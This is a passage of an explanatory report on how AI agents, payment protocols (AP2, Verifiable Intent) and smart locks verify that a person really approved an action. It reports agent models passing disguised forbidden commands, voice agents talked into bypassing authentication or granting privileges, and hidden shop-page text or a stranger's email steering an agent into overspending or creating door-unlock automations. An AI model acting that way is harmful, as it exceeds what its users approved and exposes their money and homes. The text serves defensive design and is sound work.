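where *k* is the secret key. The approval applies only to *h*. Just before acting, the executor computes *h* again from the request in front of it. If anyone has changed the recipient of an email or the number of a door, the two codes differ and nothing happens. SecureClaw let through 0.64 per cent of attacks on a standard benchmark, down from 31.5 per cent with no defence, while ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent.

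Across Jing's whole benchmark, the success rate of attacks that tried to disguise a forbidden command fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. The approval system accounts for only part of this drop, since the rate was 30.8 per cent without the operating system's sandbox, which restricts where a program can write. A building's wiring can provide a similar second layer. If the lobby controller has no connection to the doors of the flats, it cannot open them even if it approves a request by mistake.

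The full system also refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed fewer locations than the gate did. These refusals frustrate users, who see an approval followed by a failure. Setting the gate and the sandbox to allow the same locations would prevent them.

Jing also tried the simpler method of instructing models to obtain explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. GPT-6 Astra treated the bare request "please execute this" as authorization. By Jing's count, it let through all 59 disguised commands in the sample, and Claude Opus 5 let through 53. These counts include commands for which the model asked for confirmation, because Jing reasoned that an agent working alone might confirm its own request. A person answering those requests would have stopped some of the commands.

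### What callers could still talk a voice agent into

Controlling one route does not secure the others, as Li, Chen and Wei (2026) found with voice agents in *Aegis*. They simulated a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a delivery service, using seven audio models from 2025 or earlier. An automated caller had up to ten turns to succeed. In one arrangement the agent could read customer records directly, while in the other it could only send queries to the database, so it never saw the stored answers to security questions.

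| Attack | Agent reads records | Agent sends queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing authentication | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Wasting the service's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The two zeros are impressive because the seven models were the same in both arrangements. The software around them changed, and persuasion no longer produced a false login. The other attacks kept working because the agents still decided whether to grant callers' requests. For example, the bank's agent had a function for requesting a higher credit limit, and its instructions told it to help customers by calling its functions. Attacks that planted false information succeeded more often than before against five of the seven models.

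A language model scored these attacks by judging from transcripts whether the agent had gone along with the caller. With a verifier on the credit function, an agent could still agree to raise a limit, but the limit would not change without a valid token. Time-wasting needs another remedy, such as a cap on calls, because idle conversation requires no permission.

### Keys, clocks and side doors

All these guarantees depend on parts the designers assume will work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that attackers can't forge signatures, tamper with the checking software or reach a tool by another route. The last assumption is easy to break in a building. An installer's app, an old remote control or a test command left in the door controller may open the lobby without any token. Chen states that his system offers no defence if an attacker can issue tokens directly.

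If the door's clock runs five minutes slow, the courier's token works until 14:15. Ma and Schmid assume that clock error is limited and that a record of used approvals survives a crash. A controller that loses this record in a power cut would let the courier in twice.

The rules can also be wrong even if the code is correct. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote an analyser that checks rules for conflicts before deployment. In their customer-service example, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule forbade. The analyser can't detect whether a developer has trusted the wrong source. Ma and Schmid also don't claim that every action their system permits is what the user wanted. A correctly signed token can still admit a visitor the resident would have turned away.

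The signatures need adequate keys. AgentCap signs its tokens with the modern Ed25519 scheme, but older equipment may use RSA with short keys. NIST disallowed 1024-bit RSA keys for creating digital signatures after 2013. Door controllers often stay installed for many years, so their makers need a secure way to replace keys and signature software.

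## How can an agent prove that its user approved a payment?

In the block of flats, the building both issues the courier's token and checks it at the door. A payment involves more parties. The shop, the card network and the buyer's bank all need evidence that the buyer approved the purchase, and none of them heard what she told her agent. In September 2025, Google, PayPal and other companies proposed a common form for this evidence, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It relies on mandates, which are signed records of the purchase or payment a person has approved.

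Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passkeys. A FIDO working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is developing it further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August. In September, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still listed AP2 among the "contributions" to a future standard. AP2 is therefore a detailed draft, and some of its rules may change.

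### Five roles, one of them closed to language models

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase into five roles. One company can play several or all of them.

| Role | Job | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket, makes the purchase | Yes, AP2 expects one |
| Merchant | Supplies the basket and checks that the agent may buy it | Yes, except for the checks |
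| Credential provider | Holds the payment details and releases a payment token | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment and checks that the token fits the purchase | Yes, except for the checks |
| Trusted surface | Shows the buyer what she is approving and signs the mandates | No |

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* starts from the premise that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every model and agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. This makes sense even though the newest models resist most attacks, because a shop can't see which model a customer's agent runs or what strangers have recently sent it. A check that stops a hostile agent also stops a careless one, so nobody needs to estimate the model's failure rate to rely on it.

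The trusted surface is a screen or device that shows the exact action and records the person's approval. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, it can be a separate wallet, a bank's app, a browser, the phone's own software or a part of the shopping app that runs on ordinary code. A language model controlling this screen could show the buyer $150 but have her sign for $180. Ordinary code can be written to display the same fields that it signs.

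What the user tells her agent still affects what it drafts, but doesn't approve anything. This would help against the tampered speech models of Krčo and colleagues, because the false transfer request would appear on her screen as a $5,000 payment and she could decline it.

### Approving one rabbit

A buyer who is present approves an exact basket. In the sample purchase from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, it contains one adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150. The purchase takes five steps:

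1. The agent fills the basket, and the merchant signs a checkout record with the rabbit and its price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card.
3. The trusted surface shows the buyer the merchant, the rabbit and the total. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
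4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current basket, and the processor checks the token before taking the money.

A hash, a short code like SecureClaw's but with no secret key, links the two mandates. If *C* is the merchant's signed checkout, both mandates contain

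*h* = H(*C*)

Before completing the sale, the merchant recomputes the hash from the latest checkout. If somebody has added $30 for delivery, making the total $180, the new hash differs from *h* and the merchant must refuse the sale. For the same reason, a thief can't attach the payment approval for the rabbit to another basket.

A hostile agent might try to avoid these checks by asking for an ordinary checkout. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for exchanging baskets and orders, forbids this. Once the shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2 in a session, neither may switch back to an ordinary checkout, and the shop must reject any order without a mandate.

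AP2 is more useful when the buyer is away. It adds fairly little when she is looking at the screen, and its specification notes that a traditional web checkout can often replace the procedure in that case.

### Running shoes by Friday

Suppose that on Monday she tells her agent, "Buy me running shoes, at most $150, from one of these three shops, by Friday." She won't be present when it buys them, so she signs open mandates, which set limits on a future purchase. When the agent finds a pair, it writes closed mandates for that exact basket and payment and signs them with its own key. The companies that check the purchase receive both kinds of mandate and compare them.

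First, however, the agent has to turn her sentence into fields that ordinary code can compare:

| Her words | What she signs | What the software compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| "Running shoes" | Product numbers of the acceptable models, quantity one | Product number and quantity in the basket |
| "At most $150" | US dollars, maximum 15,000 cents | Amount in the closed payment mandate |
| "One of these three shops" | Three named merchants | The seller and the payee |
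| "By Friday" | An expiry time | The clock |
| (nothing) | The agent's public key | Signature on the closed mandates |

On Wednesday the agent finds one of the listed models for $180. Perhaps the shop's page contains hidden text claiming that she has raised her limit, or perhaps the model simply decides that the shoes are worth it. Either way, it signs a closed payment mandate for 18,000 cents and sends it to the credential provider, which checks whether

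0 ≤ *a* ≤ 15,000

where *a* is the amount in cents. Since 18,000 is more than 15,000, the provider returns an error and releases no payment token. The hidden text and the model's reasons play no part in the comparison. If the agent writes 15,000 in the mandate instead, it may receive a token, but the processor still has to check that the token fits the $180 purchase.

She can still buy the $180 shoes. The merchant or the credential provider can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which sends her back to the trusted surface to approve the exact basket. The same error applies to limits that the software doesn't recognise. If her mandate contained a new kind of limit, such as one on delivery time, a shop with older software would have to treat that limit as failed. This default is safer than the one Ji and colleagues chose, which allowed any action that no rule covered.

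These limits reduce the possible loss but don't remove it. A manipulated agent could pay $150 for a pair that another of the three shops sells for $110, which would cost her $40. The risk also grows the longer a mandate stays open. The open mandate in the sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate* expires after an hour, but hers stays open for most of a week. AP2's designers recommend the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, along with notifications and a way for users to manage their active mandates.

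Splitting the approval into two mandates can also keep the user's price limit private from the shop. The limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the network and the processor. A shop that uses a separate processor doesn't need to see that mandate.

### Stage seats and a second pair of shoes

Some wishes don't fit into these fields. In the documentation's example, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, "close to the main stage". The price is easy to check, but AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of limit on a basket, the allowed merchants and the acceptable items. The agent would have to list every seat that counts as close, or somebody would have to define a new kind of limit.

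AP2's first version was looser, letting a buyer approve conditions such as a budget or a product category in advance, according to PayPal's account of the launch, *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025). Categories suit the way people shop, but somebody then has to judge whether a gold sneaker is a running shoe. If the approval lists product numbers instead, the buyer makes that judgement when she signs. This is more work for her, and she may not read a long list carefully.

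A more serious weakness is that one approval could be used twice. Suppose the agent finds her shoes for $140 at two of the three shops and orders both pairs. Each payment is below $150, each basket contains one acceptable pair, and neither shop sees the other's sale. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it holds a receipt showing that the first was refused. The ordinary code that guards the agent's key has to enforce this rule. The specification permits the credential provider, the network and the processor to reject overlapping purchases, but doesn't require them to. If the agent's developer makes a mistake and none of them rejects the second payment, she pays $280 despite her $150 limit. The credential provider sees both payments, so a compulsory check there would be more dependable. AP2 already requires the checking software to add up earlier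 payments and compare them with a total budget when a mandate allows repeat purchases.

Version 0.2 defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but the example next to the definition uses 100.50. If one company's software wrote a $150 limit as 15,000 and another's read that number as dollars, the limit would become $15,000.

The rules on signatures conflict too. One page requires merchants to use a signature method that involves randomness, so that outsiders can't work out what is in a basket by hashing likely guesses. Another allows a method without randomness if the checkout contains enough random data. A later UCP text describes the conflict, and AP2's developers are tracking it. Problems like these are normal in a draft, but shops and banks need to agree on the rules before they can rely on each other's checks.

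### Amount and payee, device key, PIN

European banks have used a simpler form of transaction-specific approval since September 2019. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires a bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to tie the approval code to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation has exemptions, including one for small payments.

The European code covers less than an AP2 mandate, because a €150 payment to one shop could be for shoes or for anything else it sells. Its big advantage is that the law requires it, whereas shops can choose whether to support AP2. The code is hard to use when the buyer is absent, because on Monday there is no exact amount to approve. AP2's specification doesn't explain how an open mandate would satisfy the European rule. It does let a bank challenge any purchase, which requires the buyer to respond on a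 trusted surface such as her banking app. Her response could supply the missing approval, but she would have to be available to give it.

Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent* with Google and contributed it to FIDO alongside AP2. It describes a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, which consumers, merchants and card issuers can all rely on. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 sets out how the parties create and share an approval, while Verifiable Intent sets out how they prove it. Verifiable Intent can work with AP2 and with other protocols.

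In *Verifiable Intent*, the technical description of the agent-intent project, the record has up to three signed layers. In the first, which lasts about a year, a credential provider links the user's card to a key on her device. She uses that key to sign the second layer, which contains either the final purchase or a set of limits together with the agent's key. If she signed limits, the agent adds a third layer for the purchase it makes. Her $150 shoe limit would be in the second layer and the $180 price in the third, so anyone entitled to see both could find the mismatch.

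India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system for instant bank transfers, has accepted spoken requests since 2023. A user can say whom to pay and how much, which saves her from navigating menus, but in the standard procedure she must then approve the transfer with her PIN or, more recently, a fingerprint or face check on her phone. This procedure applies the strict rule in a service for the general public. Support for UPI transfers is planned for AP2.

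### Paying with a spoken "yes"

Other services rely more on voice recognition. On the Google and Alexa speakers that blocked purchases by strangers, a recognised voice was part of the approval. One-time passwords are optional in Microsoft's new voice check for call centres, so a business could use the voiceprint alone.

There is a good case for accepting spoken approval for small purchases. A thief gains little by ordering a kettle that goes to the owner's home, and the owner can send it back. For people who can't use a screen, a spoken order may be the only way to buy something without help. A careful service could also read the order back ("one kettle, $30, to your home address") and check the owner's voice as she answers. Her "yes" would then apply to that purchase, unlike a voiceprint that the bank checks once at the start of a call. If the service accepted only saved addresses and set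 a low spending limit, a household might reasonably prefer it to finding a phone for every order.

The case for accepting spoken approval is much weaker for transfers to new recipients, because if the order is fraudulent, the money goes to the attacker and may be impossible to recover. Reading the order back doesn't help if a cloned voice answers, and the recording would then be evidence against the real customer. European rules allow voice recognition as one factor in approving a payment, but they normally require a second, independent factor, such as possession of the customer's phone.

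### When the buyer disputes the charge

AP2 leaves copies of the evidence with several parties. The agent and the merchant can produce the checkout mandate, while the agent, the credential provider, the network and the processor can produce the payment mandate. Each mandate also has a signed receipt. An investigator checks the signatures, recomputes the basket's hash and confirms that the receipts match the mandates. How much this settles depends on the complaint:

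| Complaint | What the records prove | What they don't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "I set a limit of $150 and paid $180." | Both figures | Why the credential provider's check failed |
| "These aren't the shoes I ordered." | Which product the merchant agreed to sell | What the parcel contained |
| "I never approved this." | Which key signed the approval | Who was holding the phone |
| "I would have chosen the cheaper pair." | That the purchase met her limits | Whether the agent chose well |

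For the third complaint, it matters a great deal whose key signed the approval. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, a bank or another trusted issuer gives the buyer a digital credential, and her wallet signs with the credential's key. In the other, the agent's provider obtains her approval through its app, then signs on her behalf with a key on its own server. According to UCP's text, the shop in this second arrangement trusts that the platform's signature "implies user consent".

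The company's signature therefore proves only that the company vouched for her approval. AP2 requires the company to keep the key away from the agent, but a shop can't tell from the signature whether it did. The company may also have built the agent that made the disputed purchase, which makes its word less reliable. Verifiable Intent produces better evidence because its second layer requires the key on the buyer's own device, though a thief who has her phone and can unlock it could still use that key.

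AP2 doesn't decide whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment processor bears the loss from a bad purchase. According to its documentation, payment networks can use the records as evidence when they write rules on liability. AP2 also doesn't cover how disputes are handled, including how long anyone must keep the records. Until there are specific rules for agents, the outcome depends on existing law, card-network rules and the contracts between the companies.

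Mehrotra expected accountability to rest with "real-world entities such as the user, merchant or the issuer", not with the agent. Software can't pay compensation, so it makes sense to exclude the agent, but it would be harder to justify excluding its developer. In the case of the two $140 pairs of shoes, the developer's code should have prevented the second order, and neither the buyer nor the shops did anything wrong.

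Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a bank that claims a customer authorised a payment must show that it authenticated the payment, and its record that somebody used her card or app doesn't necessarily prove she authorised it. This partly answers Sassone's question about how a customer can defend herself against a bank that trusts its own system. A signed mandate for an exact basket is much stronger evidence than a matching voice, but the bank may still have to consider whether somebody else signed it.

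The bank also needs to receive the mandate. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to give the parties to a card payment access to what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today. If they don't exchange this information, the bank that issued her card may have to rule on a $180 charge without seeing her $150 limit.

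## What should a lock or building door require besides a request?

Relocking a door doesn't remove anyone who has already come in, so voice assistants usually require more for unlocking than for locking. Locking rarely needs more than a request, since the worst likely result is that someone gets stuck outside. Unlocking generally requires a PIN or a check on the user's phone. Locks can also accept a cryptographic key on a phone or card, which is much harder to copy than a spoken code. However, the key alone doesn't establish how far away the phone is or whether its owner wants to come in.

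### What Alexa, Google and Apple ask for

Alexa locks a door without a code. When Amazon added unlocking in 2018, owners had to re-enter their Amazon email and password in the app, choose a PIN, and say it each time they unlocked the door, according to Consumer Reports. After three failures, Alexa disabled the feature. Schlage, one of the first lock makers to support unlocking by Alexa, describes the same process, with a four-digit PIN. Amazon's lock specification, revised on 30 September 2026, keeps unlocking off by default. The Unlock message carries no PIN, so the code has to be checked before Amazon sends the message.

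Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes two checks that a device maker's own service can add to a voice command: a yes-or-no question and a PIN. To get a product certified, the maker must require the PIN for unlocking a door, opening a garage, gate or window, disarming an alarm or switching off a security camera. Google advises against the yes-or-no question for security devices. The question can catch a misheard command, for example by asking whether the user really wants the heating at 28 degrees, but it doesn't stop a stranger, who can also say "yes".

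Apple ties permission to a personal device. Siri will lock a front door for an owner who is away, but will unlock it only after the owner unlocks her device, according to Apple's *Control your home with Siri*. A HomePod speaker cannot read a fingerprint, so the user authenticates on an iPhone or iPad with her face, fingerprint or passcode, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*. *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025) complains that having to touch a phone defeats the purpose of the speaker. The rule may not always hold. On a Mac users' forum, StumpyBloke reported that HomePods unlocked the front door while the phone was locked, though another user who tried it was told to continue on an iPhone or iPad.

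Google says its Gemini phone app, which is built on a newer language model, can't unlock a door or complete any security action that needs a PIN, and sends the user to the Google Home app instead. It describes Gemini's home controls as "for convenience only". When ElPell, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, asked why a watch no longer opened the garage, a Google community specialist replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, while the older Assistant still allowed them. For now, the more capable assistant has less control over doors. Drivers may miss the old feature, as Joe does in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, where he describes giving his PIN as he pulled into the driveway, but the restriction is reasonable for a model that also reads its owner's email and calendar.

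Gemini for Home, the version for smart speakers, is a separate product. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that everyone in the home gets access at once, and that household managers can limit searches of camera history to recognised voices. It doesn't mention unlocking or PINs. In *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, the user aruffell reports that Google's assistant opens the garage without a PIN, whereas Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, began to require one for the same door. One household's experience doesn't establish how either product behaves in general, and Amazon's lock specification has no separate rule for Alexa+. But after relabelling the garage door as an awning in the home-automation software, aruffell could open it through Alexa without a PIN, so the protection evidently depended on a label that anyone configuring the system could change.

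More households will face these choices. Amazon's Ring brand plans to sell its first lock, with a fingerprint reader, a keypad and Alexa control, in early 2027 (Rao, 2026, *Ring's upcoming smart lock addresses battery worries with a hand crank*).

### A code that people say aloud

A stranger with three guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen four-digit PIN. That is adequate for a front door, provided the software enforces the three-guess limit. People don't always choose randomly, which is why Consumer Reports warns against 1-1-1-1. NIST lets agencies allow up to 100 consecutive failures in an online login, but it chose that limit with six-digit codes in mind. A hundred guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code, but a 1 in 100 chance of finding a four-digit one.

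Guessing is the smaller danger, though. Let *q* be the chance that an intruder has already heard the owner say the code. His chance of getting in with three guesses is

P(entry) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.0003

If *q* is 1 per cent, an invented but modest figure, the total is 1.03 per cent, nearly all of it from overhearing. A six-digit PIN would lower the total only to about 1.00 per cent.

Owners usually unlock a door by voice because somebody is waiting outside, and that person may overhear the PIN. A cleaner who hears it on Monday can use it on Thursday, when the family is out, perhaps by shouting it through the door. If he is already inside, he can say it to the speaker to let in a friend. The owner could change the PIN after every visitor, but few people would keep that up.

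Codes that work only once would solve the overhearing problem. NIST accepts lists of such codes for logging in, provided each code has at least six digits and the system accepts it only once. One-use codes are more practical for visitors than for an owner, who would have to read the next code from a list or a phone, and could simply use the phone to open the door.

The three-guess limit also lets a passer-by switch off voice unlocking by shouting three wrong codes. This is only a nuisance as long as the owner has an app or an ordinary key.

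### The phrase that skipped the PIN

A PIN protects a lock only against commands for which the system requests it. In the video transcribed in Gadgetory's *Hacking a smart lock by voice* (2018), the presenter had linked a custom voice command to a home-automation hub, which opened the lock without requesting a PIN. A colleague outside played the command through a window, and the door unlocked. To do the same, a burglar would have needed to know how the house was set up. The lock makers August, Kwikset and Yale confirmed that owners could create such a shortcut but discouraged it.

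Even this arrangement satisfies the strict rule, because the owner set it up in advance. Home-automation users trade similar workarounds. In the garage-door discussion, others suggested a custom routine or a virtual switch, and aruffell asked not to be lectured because "I choose what risks I can live with". That is a fair answer from someone who lives alone, but in a block of flats, one resident's shortcut on the lobby door would put all the neighbours at risk without their consent.

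Putting the check in the lock itself blocks most of these side routes. Matter's optional code requirement does this, whichever app or hub sends the command. According to Google, some Matter locks require the passcode for each remote use in the Google Home app. The owner can turn on "one-tap unlock", which saves the passcode on that phone. Anyone using the phone can then unlock the door without typing the passcode, which is fine if a thief can't get past the phone's lock screen.

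Requiring a passcode wouldn't help if the hub stored it and entered it whenever somebody said a certain phrase. The lock can check the digits but not where they came from, so it would open for anyone who knew the phrase. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's early-access tools now let personal AI agents create and change household automations. An agent misled by a stranger's email could create a shortcut that enters the passcode and keeps working long after the conversation ends. A new automation involving a lock should therefore not run until the owner approves it on her phone, on a screen the agent doesn't control.

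### Proving possession of a key

A cryptographic key avoids the main weakness of the spoken PIN because its holder can prove she has it without revealing it. This method, called challenge and response, ties the courier's token to his phone. The lock sends a random number, and the phone returns a signature of it. The lock then checks the signature and whether that key may open this door at this time.

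An eavesdropper who records the exchange gets a signature for a number that the lock will almost certainly never use again. NIST requires at least 64 random bits for such a number in a login, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. The lock stores only the public key, so a thief who takes it apart gets nothing that opens the door.

Until recently, a phone key often worked only with its maker's app. Aliro is an open standard for digital keys from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group that also maintains Matter. Schock (2026) reports in *Google Wallet öffnet Smart Locks* that Apple and Samsung already supported Aliro when Google joined them. Oberoi (2026) explains in *Google Wallet adds digital home keys to open your front door* that users of Google's preview programme could add such a key from 11 November 2026. They tap the phone on the lock, much as they would to pay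 in a shop. Alexander (2026) lists keyless entry among that month's updates in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*.

Google's key works on every compatible lock in a home. By default, it works even while the phone's screen is locked, provided somebody has unlocked the phone within the previous few hours. Oberoi presents this limit as protection against theft. It stops a thief who tries the door the next day, but one who grabs the owner's phone on her doorstep could still get in. Owners can prevent this with a setting that requires the screen lock or a fingerprint at every tap.

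### A distant phone that seems near

Challenge and response shows that the right phone took part, but not where the phone was. In a relay attack, one person stands at the door and another stands near the owner, each with a radio. They pass the lock's number to the owner's phone and send the phone's signature back. The signature is genuine, so every cryptographic check succeeds and the door opens even though the owner is across town.

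NIST warns that wireless connections are open to relay attacks and requires protection against them. It also limits wireless login links to 240 metres, about as far as Bluetooth is likely to reach. That limit may suit a laptop, but it is too long for a front door because it would cover most of the street.

Measuring the strength of the phone's signal doesn't help, because the attackers can amplify it. Ultra-wideband radio, or UWB, measures time instead. The lock sends a very short pulse and times the reply:

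*d* = *c* × (*T*round − *T*reply) ÷ 2

Here *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light (about 30 centimetres per nanosecond), *T*round is the time until the answer arrives and *T*reply is the time the phone takes to respond. If the phone is two metres away, the signals travel for about 13 nanoseconds in total. If it is 60 metres away, they travel for at least 400 nanoseconds, and no relay can shorten that, because nothing travels faster than light. The attackers' equipment adds more delay. A lock that opens only for a phone within two metres would therefore stay locked.

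The measurement has to be accurate, since an error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The pulses must also be unpredictable, or an attacker could send a fake reply early and make the phone seem closer than it is.

Many locks don't yet measure distance this way. Of the three products that worked with Google's keys at launch, only Aqara's U400 supported UWB. Schlage's Sense Pro was to support UWB with Google's keys later, although in June SecurityInfoWatch's *Schlage to Launch Sense Pro Smart Deadbolt With Hands-Free Unlock* (2026) had already described the lock as having UWB. Nuki's keypad works only by tapping. Tapping uses NFC, a radio link with a range of less than a metre, so a relay attacker has to get equipment very close to the owner's phone. This is possible on a crowded train, and the phone might respond if she unlocked it ten minutes ago. Requiring her fingerprint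 for each tap also protects against this attack.

### Encrypted commands without a permission check

A lock can encrypt its messages properly and still carry out unauthorized commands. In *A smart lock opens the front door*, Rojas (2026) recounts that the consultancy NCC Group found 11 vulnerabilities in products from the Austrian lock maker Nuki in 2022. Nuki's locks and phones exchanged encrypted messages over Bluetooth, but the software that received the commands lacked proper access controls, so an attacker could send high-privilege commands without permission. Two of NCC Group's researchers said that some of the flaws allowed full control of a device, including opening the door without the owner noticing.

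Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but software must separately check whether the sender is authorized to open the door each time it receives a command. A lock must therefore check which doors a key may open as well as whether its signature is valid. If it checked only the signature, a guest whose phone has a valid key for the garden gate could open the front door too.

Nuki released fixes on 9 June 2022, seven weeks after it learned of the problems, so the findings no longer apply to locks with updated software. They are still a good reason to buy from a company that publishes its repairs.

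### A phone in a pocket

Some locks need no tap. Bradley C (2026), in *HomeKit Weekly*, describes one for Apple Home that unlocks as the owner's phone approaches, with no app to open. This is convenient when the owner's hands are full. The key is genuine and the distance measurement may be excellent, but the owner has not asked the lock to open.

The missing element is again authentication intent, NIST's requirement that the user respond explicitly. Pressing a button on a security key counts, and so does typing in a one-time code. A face scan doesn't always count, because the camera may capture someone's face while they are doing something else. A phone can likewise respond from a pocket without its owner intending it. Suppose the owner is weeding beside her front door while a salesman waits on the step. Her phone is within two metres, so the lock opens for him. It could also open when she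 is only walking past. Oberoi reports that Google leaves unlocking on approach off by default for a similar reason.

| What the door requires | Does a recording of an earlier use open it? | Does a stolen phone open it? | What it shows about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request | Yes | Not needed | Somebody, or a loudspeaker, produced the words |
| A request and a spoken PIN | Yes | Not needed | The same |
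| A key that comes near | No | Yes, for a few hours | Nothing |
| A tap with the key | No | Yes, for a few hours | Somebody held the phone to this door |
| A tap and a fingerprint | No | Not without the owner's finger | The owner acted at this door |

*(The entries for stolen phones assume Google's default settings and that the thief doesn't know the phone's passcode.)*

A key near the door is not enough to authorize a spoken request, because nothing connects the key to the person speaking. In an example from Google's documentation, the assistant asks for further verification only if the owner's key fob is not near the door. This is better than voice alone, because shouting won't open the door while the family is away with the fob. But when the family is at home, the fob may be lying on the hall table, and a stranger on the step could open the door just by asking. Under this rule, Marcus's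 house in Missouri would have been safe only if he had taken the fob with him.

A tap connects the key to the request, because the person holding the key performs the action at that door. If the owner prefers to speak, her phone can show "Unlock the front door?" and wait for her fingerprint, roughly as Apple's system does. This takes a few extra seconds, which seems reasonable for a door to the street. For an inner door or a garden shed, many owners will reasonably choose the hands-free version.

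### "I'm the courier"

Visitors to a block of flats often have no key, and a growing number of buildings could use an AI agent to talk to them. Suppose a man presses the buzzer and says, "I'm the courier." The agent can understand him, reply in his language and find out which flat he wants, but it can't confirm that he is telling the truth. A parcel number helps a little, but anyone who has seen the label can read it out. Even a real courier may have come to the wrong building, or to a resident who doesn't want him inside.

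The agent should therefore work like a receptionist who has a telephone but no keys:

| What the agent can do | What the agent has no means of doing |
|---|---|
| Ask which flat the visitor wants, and why | Release the bolt |
| Call that flat, with his words and a camera picture | Approve the visit itself |
| Request a pass for one entry to the lobby | Issue, extend or widen a pass |
| Explain where to leave a parcel | Reveal codes, or whether a resident is away |
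| Record the visit | Change door schedules or visitor lists |

The agent's account with the door system should simply lack the functions in the right-hand column, so that a persuasive visitor has nothing to gain by talking it round. The signing service and the lobby door then handle an approved pass like the courier token described earlier. (These limits concern people coming in, and nobody leaving in a fire should need the agent's help.)

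If the courier has no suitable phone, the resident's approval could produce a short code for the keypad. Google Home's guest passcodes come close to this. They have four to eight digits and can be limited to certain dates, but without a schedule they work indefinitely, which is the wrong default for a delivery. A code that works once, within ten minutes, would be better. The system could even read it aloud at the door, because a bystander who overheard it couldn't use it after the courier had. A simpler option would be for the resident's approval to open the door directly while she watches the courier on the screen.

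The resident is now the weak point, because a visitor can press every buzzer until somebody lets him in, as people have long done. If each of 40 households would admit an unexpected caller 5 per cent of the time, independently, a visitor who tries them all has an 87 per cent chance of getting in. An AI agent that places the calls for him makes this easier. NIST describes a similar problem with phone logins, where attackers send repeated requests until the user approves one to stop the annoyance. Ordinary software should limit how many flats a single visitor can reach, and each request should show the resident whether she has a delivery due.

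Camera-based systems can be fooled in the same way without any conversation. Since May 2026, owners in Gemini for Home's early-access programme have been able to start automations from events described in plain language, such as "Amazon delivery" or "Kids walk up to door", according to Google (2026). None of Google's examples mentions a lock. Turning on the porch light for a delivery is a good use of the feature, since a mistake does little harm. If an owner used it to unlock the front door, a stranger could get in by carrying a cardboard box and dressing like a courier.

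If a lobby door is strict, parcels go back to the depot when residents are at work or asleep and miss the call. Building managers can reduce this by giving delivery companies keys to an outer parcel room, with an inner door that those keys don't open. Couriers can then get in without convincing anyone, and a thief with a courier's key can reach the parcels but not the flats.

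## Which spoken or written commands should a vehicle or robot obey?

A car or robot that obeys the wrong person can let somebody in, as a lock can, but it can also run into people. Carmakers and voice assistant companies mostly let people control the air conditioning freely by voice but require a PIN to unlock the car that way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, doesn't let its voice assistant control the steering. Police officers, firefighters and air traffic controllers are harder to make rules for because they are strangers whom drivers and pilots normally have to obey. The rules for robots that plan with language models are much less settled. In tests, spoken attacks, printed signs and hidden trigger words have redirected robots or vehicles.

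### From the air conditioning to the engine

Speech could give a person four different powers over a car: adjusting the cabin, unlocking and starting, choosing the destination, and controlling the motion.

Commands that adjust cabin comfort need the least protection. If a voice on a speakerphone sets the temperature to 65°F, the passenger can set it back. There are exceptions in a car with a human driver, since it is dangerous for the driver's seat to slide backwards on a motorway.

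Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, last updated in July 2026, gives carmakers two ways to let Alexa unlock a car or disarm its alarm. The carmaker can manage its own PIN, of at least four digits, which the customer says with each request. Or it can use Alexa's authentication confidence level, a measure of confidence in the user's identity, and refuse requests that score below 400. A voice ID helps a customer reach that level, but the customer also has to set up a personal PIN or one-time passwords.

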